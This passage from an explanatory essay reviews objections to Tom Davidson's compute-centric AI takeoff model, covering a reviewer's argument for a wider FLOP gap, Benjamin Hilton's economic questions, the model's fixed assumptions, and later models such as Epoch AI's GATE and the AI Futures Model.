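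A similar objection applies to Davidson's claim that takeoff lasts more than ten years only if AGI is very hard to train. In the essay's scenario, AI automates the easy tasks quickly, then runs short of good data for the others, and disappointed investors withdraw. Takeoff would be long even though AGI needed only a moderate amount of compute. The FTM cannot produce this scenario because it does not model data shortages or investors losing interest. Davidson's difficulty in getting the model to produce a long takeoff is therefore weak evidence against a long takeoff of this kind. His separate argument, that ten years of rapid growth in effective compute should be enough, still applies for anyone who thinks compute is the main constraint.

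### A reviewer's case for a wider gap

An outside reviewer made a different argument for a slow takeoff in written comments on the draft, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. Davidson chose 4 OOMs for the effective FLOP gap by weighing several kinds of evidence. The reviewer thinks most of them are lower bounds, so Davidson should have used the largest instead of something like an average. Comparisons between human brains, for example, indicate how much more compute a strong general intelligence needs than a weak one, but not how much harder some jobs are than others for machines.

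The reviewer prefers comparisons between different kinds of task, such as the spread of about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) among language benchmarks. Systems that learn by trial and error have needed about 4 OOMs more than language models of similar size. If both differences apply to useful work, they could add up to more than 8 OOMs between the easiest and hardest tasks.

A gap that wide is too wide for an AGI requirement of 1e36, so the reviewer's argument suggests a higher requirement as well. If the requirement stayed the same, a wider gap would make full automation arrive earlier, so the argument alone supports a slow takeoff but not a late date.

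The reviewer in fact expected AI to arrive sooner and faster than the FTM forecasts, and thought the model understates progress in algorithms. The model multiplies software by hardware, which assumes that a better algorithm improves performance by the same factor at every scale. The reviewer compared two language model designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, C, roughly as C to the power 0.18. Going from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP would therefore multiply that advantage by about 150, a gain that does not show up in measurements at today's scale. Three such inventions would together add a factor of several million.

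The reviewer also did not rule out that a new trick, like getting a model to write out its reasoning, would take AI "over the finish line" within a few years. Reasoning models have since gained a lot from that trick, but they have not yet automated every cognitive task.

The reviewer also asked for the model to be tested, for example by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the next ten years. Crox's comparison of the default growth rates with measured rates comes closest to such a test, and the defaults were too slow.

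### Hilton's questions about economics

In an online exchange, Benjamin Hilton raised several economic doubts with Davidson, including whether the model allows for the Baumol effect, in which work that machines do cheaply becomes a smaller share of the economy and work whose productivity grows slowly becomes a larger one. Davidson answered that the production function already contains it. If AI does half of all tasks and produces a hundred times as much per task as people do on the rest, then at the best-guess ρ of −0.5 the automated half accounts for only about 9% of the value of output. This also answers one of Kannegieter's points, that anything AI automates will shrink as a share of the economy.

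The value of ρ determines how tightly the remaining tasks hold back growth, and economic history offers some evidence about it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in a preliminary draft, studied automation in key sectors of the US economy and found that the productivity of machines grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general productivity combined. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines, a mechanism the FTM also relies on. But in the past, even with machines improving much faster than people, the economy grew at ordinary rates, which is what strong bottlenecks would produce. Davidson expects bottlenecks to matter much less in research than in the economy as a whole, since an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would still need factories to produce more goods.

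Hilton also thought there was little empirical support for the semi-endogenous growth theory used to forecast progress in chips and algorithms. Davidson replied that the studies Hilton cited mostly test other theories or explain how poor countries catch up with rich ones, and that he knew of no better way to predict progress from research spending. If research grows at its past rate, the theory predicts the same progress as extending past trends, and it predicts faster progress only if research grows faster. Davidson also used wide ranges for the returns to research in the random simulations, in case the historical relationship fails.

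Hilton's question about profit exposed a weakness in the model, which Davidson acknowledged. As tasks become cheap, the companies that automate them may earn less from each one, and this should affect how much they invest. The FTM does not calculate what a developer would earn from a bigger training run. Instead, investment grows faster after wake-up, at rates Davidson chose. He gave the example that AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they could not pay for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many investors had recognised what AI could do. Takeoff would then be slower than the model predicts.

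Hilton also suggested that the argument might wrongly imply something like an AI takeoff during the Industrial Revolution, which automated perhaps 70% of earlier work without causing one. Davidson agreed with the history but did not think it undermined the report. The feedback loop in the FTM depends on machines taking over research, which Industrial Revolution machines did not do.

### Features that no setting changes

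Some of these objections concern things that a user cannot adjust in the playground at all. Davidson lists most of them himself, with the direction in which each would move the results:

| What the FTM assumes | Full automation, if the assumption is wrong | Takeoff, if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI as soon as it can do a task | Later | Slower, but faster if stronger AI spreads with shorter delays than weaker AI |
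| Workers move at once to tasks AI cannot do | Later | Slower |
| Data never limits progress | Depends on how fast data grows | Slower if good data takes long to gather, faster if it comes quickly |
| Abilities improve smoothly | No direction given | Faster |
| The economy has a fixed list of tasks | Later if people have to do the new ones | Slower if people have to do the new ones |

The last row follows from the adjustment Davidson recommends to users who expect many new tasks. His list of limitations does not include it.

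Adoption delays matter most for early systems. If firms take years to adopt them, those systems contribute less to research and investment, which delays everything that follows. But if firms adopt AGI much faster than they adopted its predecessors, AI's effects are concentrated towards the end. Davidson accounts for part of this by counting only tasks that firms could hand over within a year, which narrows the gap. The reviewer objected that a narrow gap and a real delay can shorten takeoff equally and still produce very different histories. Software progress can accelerate towards a vertical line only if the delay between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero, so a minimum delay of even a few weeks would prevent this.

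The assumption that workers can move to whatever work is now most valuable causes little error if AI takes over parts of jobs. A programmer whose AI writes the code, for example, can spend the day on design. The assumption fails when AI takes over whole occupations, such as trucking, Davidson's example, where drivers can't easily switch to the most valuable work. He expects AI to take over AI research piece by piece, so he thinks the error is small for forecasts of AI capabilities and larger for forecasts of economic output.

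Davidson suggests accounting for data by measuring the gap in both compute and data, so that developers could cross it with more of either. Rising budgets and help from AI would increase the supply of data too. But the supply of high-quality data has not been doubling every one to three years the way compute has.

Smooth progress is the only assumption that would clearly imply a faster takeoff if it were wrong, because a sudden jump could cross even a wide gap quickly. Davidson's probabilities allow for both sudden jumps and delays.

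New tasks are the hardest of these problems to fix. Davidson advises making ρ more negative and choosing an AGI requirement that covers any tasks invented along the way. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that the requirement would then depend on when AGI arrives. Few new tasks will exist if AGI comes in 2030, but there may be many if it comes in 2060, so the user has to estimate the arrival date before running the model to forecast it. The reviewer pointed out an effect in the other direction, which is that AI may also do useful work that no person could ever do. That would raise output, and perhaps research, before AI had taken over all human work.

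### Models that replaced the disputed parts

Davidson told Hilton that Epoch AI was working on a model in which companies invest to make money. Epoch AI published one in March 2025, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In *GATE* (2025), as in the FTM, investment buys compute, compute makes AI capable of more tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. But GATE has no wake-up. It sets investment by looking ahead to the gains from future automation, so spending can rise before AI has automated much. Increasing spending rapidly is expensive, because the model adds extra costs for building up chips and other capital quickly.

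Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who reviewed the GATE paper, thought the model was better than earlier ones, including Davidson's, at showing how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories. GATE also has optional settings for two things the FTM cannot vary, how easily workers move between tasks and how uncertain investors are. Like the FTM, though, it assumes that only more computation and better algorithms make AI more capable, so it leaves out the role of data.

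Deriving investment from returns may not make the forecast later. The costs of rapid expansion and nervous investors slow spending, but foresight brings it forward. Spending on training since 2022 fits investors with foresight better than the FTM's rule, because it grew much faster than the default well before AI was adding trillions of dollars to output.

Epoch AI's guide to GATE gives no year for full automation to compare with the FTM's median of 2043. Epoch AI warns that the model's outputs are not its own forecasts, that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns, and that some settings produce errors because the program fails to find the best investment path. In 2025, an Epoch AI researcher published a personal median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, or about 2045. This is close to the FTM's median, but the milestones are similar rather than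 identical, because Davidson also counts the thinking involved in manual jobs. The researcher noted that many colleagues expected full automation much sooner.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced another disputed part of Davidson's model, the training requirement taken from comparisons with brains. Its forecasters work from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, so they do not have to guess what share of the economy's tasks a given training run would let AI perform, and the shape of Davidson's curve below 20% does not affect their forecast. But they have to assume that progress to longer coding tasks leads to AI that can replace a company's programmers.

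Its main milestone, the Automated Coder, is not comparable to the FTM's arrival date, because an AI company could reach it while AI was still unable to choose good experiments, let alone do most of the work in the rest of the economy. METR's simpler model is a closer match, because it forecasts when AI will have automated 99% of AI research. In the FTM, this happens shortly before full automation of the economy, since research is somewhat easier to automate and progress at the end is very fast. METR's date of around 2032 is therefore roughly ten years earlier than the FTM's median for a similar event.
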